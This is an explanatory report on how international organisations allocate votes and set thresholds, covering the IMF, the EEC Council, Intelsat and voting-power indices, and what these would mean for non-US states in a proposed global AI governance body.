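# Voting rules in international organisations and what they would mean for non-US states in a global AI body

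## How international organisations share out votes

International organisations are bodies that states set up, usually by treaty, to act together on matters such as trade, disease or nuclear safety. Their voting rules set how many votes each member has, how many votes a proposal needs to pass, and whether one member can block it. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes roughly follow the size of a member's economy. Governments and researchers have proposed a global AI body, an intergovernmental organisation that would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or develop it jointly. Because most leading AI companies are American, it matters a great deal to other governments what each of them could get adopted, block or have enforced in such a body.

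### What the rules have to settle

Most of the variety in international organisations' voting rules comes from a few choices, although *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes the variety as "bewildering".

The founders of an international organisation may give each member one vote, or they may choose weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, usually based on how much they pay in or how much they use a shared system. Such weights favour rich countries. In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) calculate that high-income countries hold about 70% of the votes in the IMF, and that the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, holds about 41%. Relative to national income, 1% of IMF votes also costs the poorest fifth of countries roughly 26 times as much as it costs the richest fifth.

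Organisations also set a threshold, the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. It can be just over half (a simple majority), a larger share (a supermajority), or unanimity. Many organisations use different thresholds for different decisions. The IMF requires 85% to change its founding agreement or its members' quotas, the sums on which their votes depend, and less for other business. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires three quarters to waive a member's obligations and two thirds to admit a new member. The strictest thresholds tend to apply to money, security and amendments to the founding treaty, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that took about twenty hours and relied partly on conversations with language models.

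Organisations can also adopt proposals by consensus, without a vote. This usually means that the chair declares a proposal adopted because no member present objects, which is a weaker test than requiring every member to say yes. The definition varies, however. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) cites the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, which allows consensus even if one or two members object.

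A veto is the ability of one member to stop a decision alone. A treaty can give a veto to named members, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council, or a member can have one because it holds enough votes to block the required majority. The IMF's agreement gives the United States no explicit veto, but the United States is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, so nothing that needs 85% can pass without it. Some treaties divide members into chambers, which are groups with similar interests, and require each chamber to consent separately.

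Vote shares matter less when decisions are not binding. Forethought recounts that powerful states, expecting to be outvoted in the General Assembly, made sure its resolutions would not be binding. Western governments likewise accepted equal votes in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and a member could easily leave. Equal votes are easiest to obtain where they commit powerful states to the least, so a government bargaining over an AI body would have to consider its voting power together with how far decisions bind members.

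### Stopping a decision and getting one adopted

Suppose an organisation has five members and 100 votes. One large member holds 40 and four small members hold 15 each. The table shows their position under three voting thresholds.

| Threshold | Can the large member stop a proposal alone? | Small members it needs in order to pass one | Small members needed to stop a proposal it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
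| More than half | No | One | Four |
| 70% | Yes | Two | Three |
| Unanimity | Yes, and so can any other member | Four | One |

As the threshold rises, the small members gain power to block but lose power to initiate, that is, to get a decision adopted. They can more easily form a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a decision. But the four of them together have 60 votes, which is enough to adopt a proposal that the large member opposes under a simple majority but not at 70%. The large member also gains power to block and loses power to initiate, because at 70% it has a veto but must win over two other members instead of one.

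The value of a veto depends on what happens when nothing passes. It is worth much more to a state that wants to keep things as they are than to one that wants change. A veto also applies only to the organisation's own decisions. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how Turkey used the consensus rule in NATO, the Western military alliance, to block the alliance's planning for operations over Libya in March 2011. By then, France, Britain and the United States had begun the air campaign as a coalition that did not include Turkey, and Turkey's seat in NATO gave it no vote on what the coalition did.

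### From unanimity to weights and vetoes

Early international organisations decided by unanimity, on the legal ground that a sovereign state cannot be subject to a decision it has not accepted. During the drafting of the League of Nations Covenant, the British delegate Robert Cecil held that international decisions "must by the nature of things be unanimous" (quoted in Zamora, 1980, *Voting in International Economic Organizations*).

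In the nineteenth century, governments founded technical unions to connect their networks, including the telegraph union in 1865 and the postal union in 1874. Unions of this sort began to decide by majority because unanimity was impractical, their powers were narrow enough that states would risk losing a vote, and their experts minded being outvoted less than diplomats did. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, formally kept unanimity for important questions but increasingly used procedures that allowed a majority to decide.

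Weighted voting predates the IMF. The earliest case Zamora found is the Rhine navigation commission, set up at the start of the nineteenth century, which used weighted votes to choose its chief inspector. Some later bodies, such as the International Institute of Agriculture, let each state choose its contribution class, which determined its number of votes. After the First World War, the organisations that managed trade in single commodities also adopted weighted voting, since exports and imports were an obvious basis for the weights.

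Discussion of voting rules still centres on the arrangements made in 1944 and 1945. At the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, governments created the IMF and the World Bank with weighted votes. Members could no longer choose their own weight. The IMF's founders used a formula for economic strength to set quotas, and based votes on those quotas. A year later, the UN Charter gave every state an equal vote in the General Assembly and five states a veto in the Security Council. Most UN agencies adopted majority voting, often with a supermajority for important matters. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries, by then a large part of the membership, campaigned against weighted voting, with little success at the IMF and World Bank.

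The best-known count of voting rules across international organisations is Blake and Payton's. They classified 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 by the rule that each one's highest body originally used for ordinary business. About 45% had majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Weighted voting has become rarer among new organisations since the late 1970s. The count omits any other rules an organisation may use and any later change in how it votes. Half of the organisations started with fewer than ten members, so a typical one is much smaller than the UN.

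Gould raises the more serious objection that Blake and Payton count consensus as unanimity. In a separate set of 219 organisations, Gould found that consensus was the main rule in 27% of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Strict unanimity, counted separately, was the least common rule. The 35% is therefore better read as the share of organisations in which a determined member could usually hold up a decision than as the share in which every member must vote yes.

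Two of Blake and Payton's patterns are relevant to AI, and they suggest different voting rules. Organisations with major powers among their founding members are more likely to have weighted votes, while those that deal with security are more likely to have unanimity, though the evidence for the second pattern is more mixed. A global AI body that included the United States or China would probably both have a major power among its founders and deal with security.

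### The price of a strict threshold

Posner and Sykes explain the variety of voting rules by two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses a member suffers when others outvote it. Raising the threshold from a half to three fifths or four fifths reduces the risk of being outvoted, because fewer members can end up on the losing side, but each agreement takes longer and more proposals fail. Under unanimity no member can be outvoted, but any member can block a decision that all the others support.

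From this they predict that states with similar interests will accept lower thresholds, since a majority of like-minded partners is unlikely to harm any of them much, while states with divergent interests will insist on higher ones. They think no existing system handles the trade-off well. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. A member with a lot at stake could then buy more influence, but at a steep cost. They concede that quadratic voting may be too unfamiliar for governments to adopt soon.

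There is some evidence that states fear being outvoted, and that requiring consensus makes it harder for an organisation to solve problems. When producers of aluminium ore founded the International Bauxite Association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among them and feared that the developing countries would always outvote it. Blake and Payton relate that the others accepted unanimity to get Australia to join. In a survey of about a thousand delegates to some fifty organisations, summarised by Forethought, delegates rated their organisation as worse at solving problems where it decided by consensus. These ratings are impressions rather than measured results, though delegates see the decision-making first-hand.

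Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model a world in which no outside authority can make a country follow a decision it voted against. They find that unanimity is then the best rule under a wide range of conditions, because a majority gains little from passing a decision that the losing countries ignore. In a global AI body, a vote to restrain American laboratories would bind them only if the US government enforced it, whether by choice or under pressure.

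### Regulating AI and building it

A global AI body could do either of two quite different jobs, and the same voting rule would serve a member differently in each.

A regulator would set standards, carry out inspections and perhaps ban some activities. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. If a regulator fails to reach a decision, companies can carry on as before. A veto would therefore benefit the state whose companies are ahead, while states that fear those companies would need the power to initiate action.

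Members of a joint AI project would fund and build advanced AI together, possibly up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. They would vote on budgets, sites, security and the use of the finished system. One precedent is ITER, the fusion reactor that seven members are building in France. The European Union has about 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have about 9.1% each, but decisions on the budget and new members must be unanimous. Another precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which the US held the majority of votes. A joint project cannot spend money without a decision, so a veto gives even a small partner bargaining power, unless the largest partner would rather go ahead alone.

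### What exists in December 2026

Governments have so far created forums for discussing AI but very few bodies that can make decisions about it. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue gives every country a voice, and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By Guterres's count, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion of AI. When the Dialogue opened, the news site GDN Online noted that governments had not convened it to write a treaty.

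At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He asked them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the proposal. The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said yes and wanted it made a condition of sale, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

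Britain and France have their own initiatives. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain intends to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. France's initiative, the Paris Call, is a voluntary declaration for governments and companies. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles for market access. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. China has backed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

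The US lead in AI complicates all these efforts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the large AI systems in its dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. The data end in March 2025 and cover only a minority of the world's large AI systems, so the present US share may well be different. But if a global AI body allocated votes by computing power, much as the IMF does by economic size, a US share near 75% would let the United States pass any proposal that needed a two-thirds majority on its own, and the other members combined could pass nothing without it.

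## Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Suppose that a body allocated votes by computing power and required 80% of them to pass a decision. The United States, with 75% of the votes, would need the support of either China, with 15%, or the remaining countries voting together, with 10%. China would then have 50% more votes than those countries but no more power.

Mathematicians and political scientists measure this gap between votes and power with power indices. The two in common use can give very different results for the same organisation.

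### Counting the votes that matter

The Banzhaf index takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who wrote about weighted voting in the 1960s. It starts from a list of every possible coalition, meaning every group of members that might vote yes together. A coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Let ηᵢ be the number of coalitions to which member i is critical. The index is that member's share of all such cases among the n members:

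βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

Dividing ηᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead gives the absolute Banzhaf index, which is the chance that member i's vote decides the outcome if each of the other members votes by tossing a coin.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other index in 1954. Imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. At some point a new arrival brings the total up to the threshold, and that member is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which a given member is pivotal:

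φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every losing coalition that member i would turn into a winning one by joining, and s is the number of members in that losing coalition. The factorials count the orders in which those members come before i and all the others come after.

The best-known example is the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Without Luxembourg, seven coalitions of the other five members could reach 12.

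| Coalition | Votes | Number of such coalitions | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three large states | 12 | 1 | Each large state |
| Three large states and one middle-sized state | 14 | 2 | Each large state |
| Three large states and both middle-sized states | 16 | 1 | None |
| Two large states and both middle-sized states | 12 | 3 | All four |

Each large state is critical in five of these coalitions and each middle-sized one in three, for a total of 21 cases. Luxembourg can join any of the seven or stay out, which doubles every count but doesn't change the proportions. A large state therefore has 5/21 of the power, or 23.8%, and Belgium and the Netherlands have 3/21 each, or 14.3%. Luxembourg has none, because its single vote would matter only if the other states in a coalition had exactly 11 votes, and they all hold even numbers of votes. The Shapley–Shubik index gives similar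 results: 23.3% for a large state, 15% for a middle-sized one and zero for Luxembourg.

Luxembourg held almost 6% of the votes, but Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls it probably the most famous case of a country with votes and no influence. The treaty softened this result by requiring unanimity for some decisions. Proposals that did not come from the European Commission also needed four governments in favour, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Luxembourg's lack of influence came as much from the threshold as from its having only one vote. With a threshold of 11, two large states could have passed a proposal with any two of the three smaller ones, and Luxembourg would have had the same power as Belgium, which had twice its votes.

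In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman used the same count of critical cases to measure two kinds of power. A member's power to prevent action is its number of critical cases divided by the number of winning coalitions, and its power to initiate action is that same number divided by the number of losing coalitions. In the 1958 Council, with Luxembourg included again, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions won and 50 lost. France scored 71% for preventing action and 20% for initiating it, while Belgium scored 43% and 12%. Even the large states had much more power to stop a proposal than to get one passed.

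### When one member can block alone

A member has a veto if its share of the votes is greater than 100% minus the threshold for passing a proposal, because the other members cannot reach the threshold without it. A member therefore needs more than 15% of the votes for a veto when the threshold is 85%, and more than 25% when it is 75%.

The United States has 16.49% of the votes at the IMF. In April 2026 it had 16.05% at the World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), according to the World Bank's *United States* page. The page also gives the US share in two sister institutions, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies, and the International Development Association (IDA), which lends to the poorest countries. Forethought is the source for the thresholds at all of these institutions. China is the largest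 shareholder in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that opened in 2016 without the United States. China has held a little over 26% of the votes there in recent years, and the bank's founding agreement requires 75% of the votes and two thirds of the members for the most important decisions.

| Institution | Largest member and its share | Decision | Threshold | Veto? |
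|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | United States, 16.49% | Amendments and quota changes | 85% | Yes |
| IBRD | United States, 16.05% | Amendments | 85% | Yes |
| IBRD | United States, 16.05% | Adding board directors | 80% | No |
| IBRD | United States, 16.05% | Increasing capital | 75% | No |
| IFC | United States, 16.96% | Increasing capital | 85% | Yes |
| IDA | United States, 9.56% | Amendments | 80% | No |
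| AIIB | China, about 26% | Amendments and increases in capital | 75% | Yes |

A country with the same share of the votes can have a veto over one decision and not another, because different decisions require different majorities. A government offered a seat in a global AI body would need to know the majority required for each kind of decision, because it could learn little about its power from its vote share alone.

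Other members of the IMF can block too, if they combine. According to the vote shares Petróczy lists, Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium together hold 15.42%, just enough to stop an amendment. Brazil, Russia, India and China hold 13.52% and fall short, but Indonesia and Iran would take them to 15.21%. The United States can block an amendment alone, while all five or six governments in these groups would have to hold firm.

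Middle powers have joined such bodies despite holding small shares of the votes. Britain has 3.77% at the IBRD, according to the World Bank's *United Kingdom* page. Forethought puts Britain at around 3% of the AIIB's votes and the Netherlands at around 1%, and both countries joined knowing that China would dominate. But a member loses little when a bank makes a loan it dislikes to someone else, and it could lose much more from a rule on advanced AI that it opposed.

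### The American veto in use

The IMF's long-running reform of its quotas shows how a veto can delay change. The US Congress shapes American participation in the IMF through funding and authorisation laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) explains. An earlier reform, which gave emerging economies more influence, waited more than five years for Congress to approve it, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*.

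The current round, the Sixteenth General Review of Quotas, has followed a similar course. In December 2023 the IMF's Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, adopted a 50% increase in all quotas. The increase takes effect only when members with at least 85% of the quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Of the ten members with the most votes, only the United States and Italy had not consented. The United States has about 17.4% of the quotas, so even if the other 58 remaining members had all consented, the total would have reached only around 82.6%, still below the required 85%.

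The IMF's Executive Board, which runs its daily business, can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast. It has done so repeatedly, most recently in May 2026, when it moved the date to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). A majority could therefore keep the proposal open without being able to bring it into force. In April 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase during the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources and repeated that the United States wanted a Fund based on quotas, as *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports. The veto has mainly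 caused delay, and it has not left the IMF short of money because the IMF has extended most of its temporary loans from members.

The IMF quota increase that the other members are waiting for would not give them more say, because every quota would rise by the same percentage and the shares would hardly move. Ethiopia has 0.09% of the votes and would still have about that share afterwards (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*).

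Any real redistribution has been left to the next review, the seventeenth. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) settled on the Diriyah Guiding Principles as the basis for that review. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' places in the world economy, the poorest members should keep their shares, and no single review should change any member's share excessively. Members have agreed to work on a new quota formula but have not yet agreed on one. The G-24, the developing countries' group at the Fund, welcomed the principles and asked for "timely and meaningful progress" in its *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026).

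Any proposal from the seventeenth review will need 85% of the votes, and therefore American consent. The US share is only about one and a half percentage points above the level needed for a veto. The United States would lose its veto if all other members' votes grew by 12% while its own stayed the same, but it can block any such change. Congress may also want conditions. In April 2026, Representative Pete Sessions introduced a bill that would require the United States to oppose a quota increase for any of the ten largest shareholders that failed tests on exchange rates and reporting, unless the president waived the rule (congress.wiki, *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, 2026).

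An AI body risks keeping its founding vote shares after they are out of date. The distribution of computing power could change a great deal in five years, and a member with a veto over reallocating votes would have no reason to agree to a change quickly.

### What a higher threshold does to power

If the weights are so hard to change, members could try to change the threshold instead. Petróczy examines this possibility for the IMF's Board of Governors, which decides most matters by simple majority and a few by an 85% majority. She calculates the Banzhaf index of all 191 members at each threshold from 50% to 87%. The members can form 2¹⁹¹ coalitions, too many to list, so she uses a program that stores the voting game as a compact decision diagram.

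She then asked which threshold brings members' power closest to their vote shares. Minimising the sum of the absolute gaps between the two gives 59%. Minimising the sum of the squared gaps gives 58%, as does minimising the largest relative gap, a test that keeps small countries from being lost in the total. At 58%, the largest relative gap in either direction is Japan's, at less than 3%.

The results for a few countries at the two thresholds the IMF actually uses look like this.

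| Country | Power at 50% | Vote share | Power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 16.49% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 6.14% | 2.90% |
| China | 5.49% | 6.08% | 2.90% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.63% | 2.73% |
| Canada | 2.04% | 2.22% | 2.58% |
| South Korea | 1.60% | 1.73% | 2.28% |
| Ethiopia | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.15% |

Under a simple majority, the United States has a far larger share of the power than of the votes, while the other large members have a smaller one. Dennis Leech and Robert Leech concluded in 2006 and 2013 that the system also enhanced American power at everyone else's expense under earlier IMF quotas. They also tested a return to the 1946 level of basic votes, which every member receives in equal number. According to Petróczy's summary, this would improve the position of poor countries but still leave the United States with outsized power.

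The American index falls from 16.93% at a 58% threshold, almost exactly the US vote share, to 2.90% at 85%. That puts the United States level with Japan, China and Germany, even though it is the only member with a veto. This happens because the index assumes that countries vote at random. When 191 countries do so, hardly any coalition reaches 85%, and most that do exceed it only slightly, so losing any member with a few per cent of the votes defeats the proposal. The United States is critical to every winning coalition, and Japan to practically all of them. The same figures imply that South Korea is critical to about 79% of winning coalitions and Ethiopia to about 5%.

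In practice, a proposal's sponsors bargain until they have a comfortable margin. A Japanese vote against then makes no difference, because the other members have almost 94% of the votes. A US vote against defeats the proposal, however comfortable the margin looked. The 2.90% figure is calculated correctly, but it is a poor guide to who has to be consulted.

A higher threshold also makes decisions rarer. Petróczy measures this by the proportion of all possible coalitions that win, which she calls the power of the body to act. It is around half under a simple majority, 26.16% at 58% and 23.28% at 59%, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold to match power more closely to votes therefore roughly halves the IMF's power to act, at least when members vote at random.

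For founders of an AI body, the main limit of the 58% result is that Petróczy takes the IMF's weights as the intended distribution of power. Countries that think those weights are unjust will not be much reassured that power matches them. Petróczy also writes that the 2023 quota increase took effect at the end of 2024, which the IMF's own papers contradict, but the result holds either way because raising every quota by the same percentage barely changes the shares.

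The figure also belongs to the IMF's particular membership. For other bodies, Petróczy cites a formula by Ruff from 2009, in which w stands for the members' vote shares:

q* = ½ (1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

The formula gives a threshold of 60.91% for the IMF, close to her result. For the six-member Council of 1958 it gives about 72%. The actual threshold was almost the same, at 12 votes in 17, or 71%, but Luxembourg still had no power. The formula is useful for organisations with many members, but an AI body that began with half a dozen would have to work through its coalitions by hand, as in the table above.

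More votes do not always give a member more power. Fischer and Schotter proved in 1978 that in any weighted system with at least seven voters, a member's power can rise when its share of the votes falls. Dreyer and Schotter found in 1980 that a proposed revision of the IMF's votes would have reduced the voting weight of 38 countries while increasing their Banzhaf power.

### One large member and a hundred small ones

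Petróczy uses an invented example to show how much the two indices can differ. One member has 20% of the votes, and 100 small members have 0.8% each. The threshold is half of the votes. The large member has 74% of the power according to the Banzhaf index and 25% according to the Shapley–Shubik index.

The large member decides the outcome whenever between 38 and 62 of the small members vote yes, and both numbers depend on how often that happens. If each small member votes by tossing a coin, the number of yes votes clusters around 50 and falls between 38 and 62 about 99% of the time. The large member is then almost always decisive, while any one small member is decisive about once in 300 votes. Shapley and Shubik's random ordering instead makes every number of supporters from 0 to 100 equally likely. Only 25 of those 101 numbers lie between 38 and 62, which gives the 25%.

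The indices disagree because they make different assumptions about how members' opinions are related. The Banzhaf index assumes that members make up their minds independently. The Shapley-Shubik index in effect assumes that they share a common leaning, strong or weak, for or against, so that lopsided results are as likely as close ones. When the small members lean the same way, they can decide the result however the large member votes.

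Splitting the small members' 80% of the votes more finely widens the gap. With 50 small members, the large one has 48% of the Banzhaf power, and with 200 it has 98%, although its share of the votes has not changed. Its Shapley–Shubik index stays close to 25% throughout. On Banzhaf's assumption, fragmentation weakens the small states because their votes mostly cancel one another out.

The small states could gain power by voting as a bloc. Suppose 25 of the 100 agree to settle each question by a majority among themselves and then all vote the same way. Their bloc has 20% of the votes, as many as the large member. If every state still chooses its initial position by coin toss, the large member is now decisive about half the time instead of 99%. A state inside the bloc is decisive about once in 12 votes, up from once in 300. Small states outside the bloc also gain, to about once in 22, because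 they decide the result when the bloc and the large member vote on opposite sides.

The gain looks far smaller on the Shapley–Shubik index, which puts the 25 states' combined power at about 19% before the pact and about 22% after it. If they already agreed on most things, a promise to vote together adds little. The pact also requires each state to sometimes vote against its own view, and it gives the large member a strong incentive to tempt away the few states whose votes decide the bloc's internal majority.

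Strand and Rapkin tested regional blocs on the IMF's actual votes in 2005. In Petróczy's account of their study, a united Europe could rival or even surpass the United States, which otherwise remained dominant in nearly every scenario. Asian countries struggled to match the United States even when they combined, and could do so only within APEC, a wider Pacific grouping that the United States belongs to and would have dominated. For middle powers hoping to pool their votes in an AI body, the European result is the encouraging one, but it assumes that European governments would agree on a position and keep to it.

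### Countries do not toss coins

Critics object that both indices ignore what members want. In the example of the 100 small states, how often the large member wins depends on how the others vote, even though the voting rule stays the same. If all the small states favour inspections of AI laboratories and the large member does not, the large member loses every vote on them by 80% to 20%, whatever its Banzhaf index. If the small states instead divide evenly on every question, the large member always wins.

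One reply is that founders write voting rules meant to last decades, without knowing which disputes will come up or who will be allied with whom, so it is reasonable to leave preferences out. The other is empirical. In 2002 Dennis Leech compared the indices with evidence on bodies that have a few large shareholders and many tiny ones, and found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's real influence. Petróczy uses only Banzhaf's index for this reason. The reason is fair at a simple majority but much weaker at an 85% threshold, where Banzhaf's index puts the United States level with Japan.

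Some researchers have tried to build countries' preferences into measures of voting power. Aleskerov and colleagues weighted the possible IMF coalitions by how likely the countries were to work together, using regional ties in one paper and trade in another. At the 85% threshold, the group of countries led by the Netherlands ranked above the United States, even though the United States is the only country with a veto. That makes the measure hard to use as advice, but the result shows how much the ranking depends on guesses about who would side with whom.

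In an AI body, the state whose companies lead will probably resist rules that slow them down, so the other members can calculate how many votes they would need to outvote it. With the IMF's present shares, a proposal that the United States opposed would need about 60% of the remaining votes under a simple majority, 69% at Petróczy's 58% threshold, and 84% at a 70% threshold. At an 85% threshold, it could not pass.

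## Intelsat, an organisation with a US majority

The United States started with 61% of the votes in Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. This let it settle ordinary business alone, whereas in the IMF it can block the most important decisions but needs other members' votes to pass anything. Eighteen other founding countries accepted Intelsat's terms in 1964, but they had negotiated much better ones by 1973.

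### Why the United States shared the network

In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that he wanted a global satellite system as well as a moon landing. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites, and Kennedy's government hoped that a network open to poorer countries would win them over. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the government also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T planned medium-altitude satellites, which needed costly ground stations, and it had little commercial reason to serve routes other than the busy one to Europe.

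Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. The act provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), which would set up a global satellite system with other countries. US allies had not pressed for a joint system, and the US government did not yet have a serious plan for how one would work.

The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed other governments' cooperation to use them for international calls. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other government had signed up. An international call required a ground station at each end, so foreign governments had to build stations or let Americans build them. Governments also decided jointly, with one vote per country, which radio frequencies satellites could use.

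The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) concluded that a commercially viable system needed some kind of European participation. Leasing channels to the Europeans would have been simpler and would have given the US the most control. But European governments had become interested in investing, largely because Britain seemed ready to do so.

The same officials thought American bargaining power might be at its peak, because the United States had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they could not do it. They could still negotiate as a group, and they refused the separate talks that Comsat wanted with each country. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* attaches their reply, in which they said they were "determined to negotiate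 in common". The United States in turn insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the European bloc.

European governments also objected to a plan for the US military to share the satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly told the others that they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for American forces. The US military eventually set up its own satellites, though European objections were probably only part of the reason.

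### What the allies received

The interim agreement, signed in August 1964, gave each member a quota, which was its share of the costs, ownership and votes (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The founders expected to spend $200 million, so Britain's 8.4% came to $16.8 million and Japan's 2% to $4 million. Members could refuse to pay more than these amounts and could leave at three months' notice.

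In exchange, they got satellite channels, a return on their capital and the right to run their own ground stations. They also had a claim to manufacturing contracts in rough proportion to their quotas, but only when their companies matched rival bids on quality, price and delivery time. That condition made the claim less valuable to countries whose companies were years behind.

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the agreement excluded launch rockets. Europe therefore got little help with the technology it most needed to do without the United States. These terms were narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical data that Forethought lists among the benefits.

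The Europeans also obtained a promise to renegotiate. The members' governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. The permanent agreement had to let every member contribute to general policy.

### Votes by telephone traffic

The founders set the quotas by estimating how much each country would use the satellites, based on its long-distance telephone traffic. They counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres as well as international ones. This raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

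At a meeting in Geneva in June 1964, Soviet officials questioned basing an American majority on telephone calls while largely ignoring television. The Americans answered that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years (Tubby, *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*). Telephone traffic was a plausible basis for votes, but it also gave the United States the majority it wanted.

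Forethought puts the opening US share at 60.1%, but the agreement's list of quotas gives 61.0%, as does Doyle in *International Satellite Communications and the Law*. The difference determines whether the US majority was permanent. Whenever a new member joined, everyone else's quota shrank in proportion, but the quotas granted to later members could not exceed 17% in total, so the US share could not fall below 83% of its opening level. That minimum is 50.6% if the US started at 61%, close to the 50.5% that Forethought reports, but if it started at 60.1%, the minimum is 49.9% and the US could have lost its majority.

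| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if later members reached the 17% cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Later members | None | 17.0% |

### Who could block what

The governing committee decided ordinary business by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with 61% of the vote in 1964, could pass or stop a proposal without any ally. Fourteen kinds of decision needed a larger majority, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users, the terms for new members and the fee that Comsat received for managing the system. To pass one of these, supporters needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own vote, or 73.5% in 1964. The other members had 39% between them, so the United States had a veto, but it also needed 12.5 points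 from them to pass its own proposals.

The European founders could block such a decision if all 30.5 of their points were cast against it, because the remaining 8.5 points, held by Canada, Japan and Australia, were too few for the United States to reach the threshold. But Britain, France and West Germany all had to oppose it. If any one of them had joined those three countries in supporting the proposal, the United States would have had enough votes. France and West Germany together had 12.2 points, slightly too few to carry a proposal with the United States alone.

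For some decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 points. Europe could therefore delay a contract for two months, but then these three countries could pass it with the United States. Britain had 8.4 points, just too few to take the place of all three. A European boycott would not have worked either, because a quorum also required only the largest member and another 8.5 points.

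| Decision | Votes needed besides those of the US | Could Europe block it alone in 1964? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | None | No |
| The fourteen listed kinds | 12.5 points | Yes |
| Choice of the first global satellites, after 60 days | 8.5 points | No |
| Budget items, contracts and launches for the first two phases, after 60 days | 8.5 points | No |

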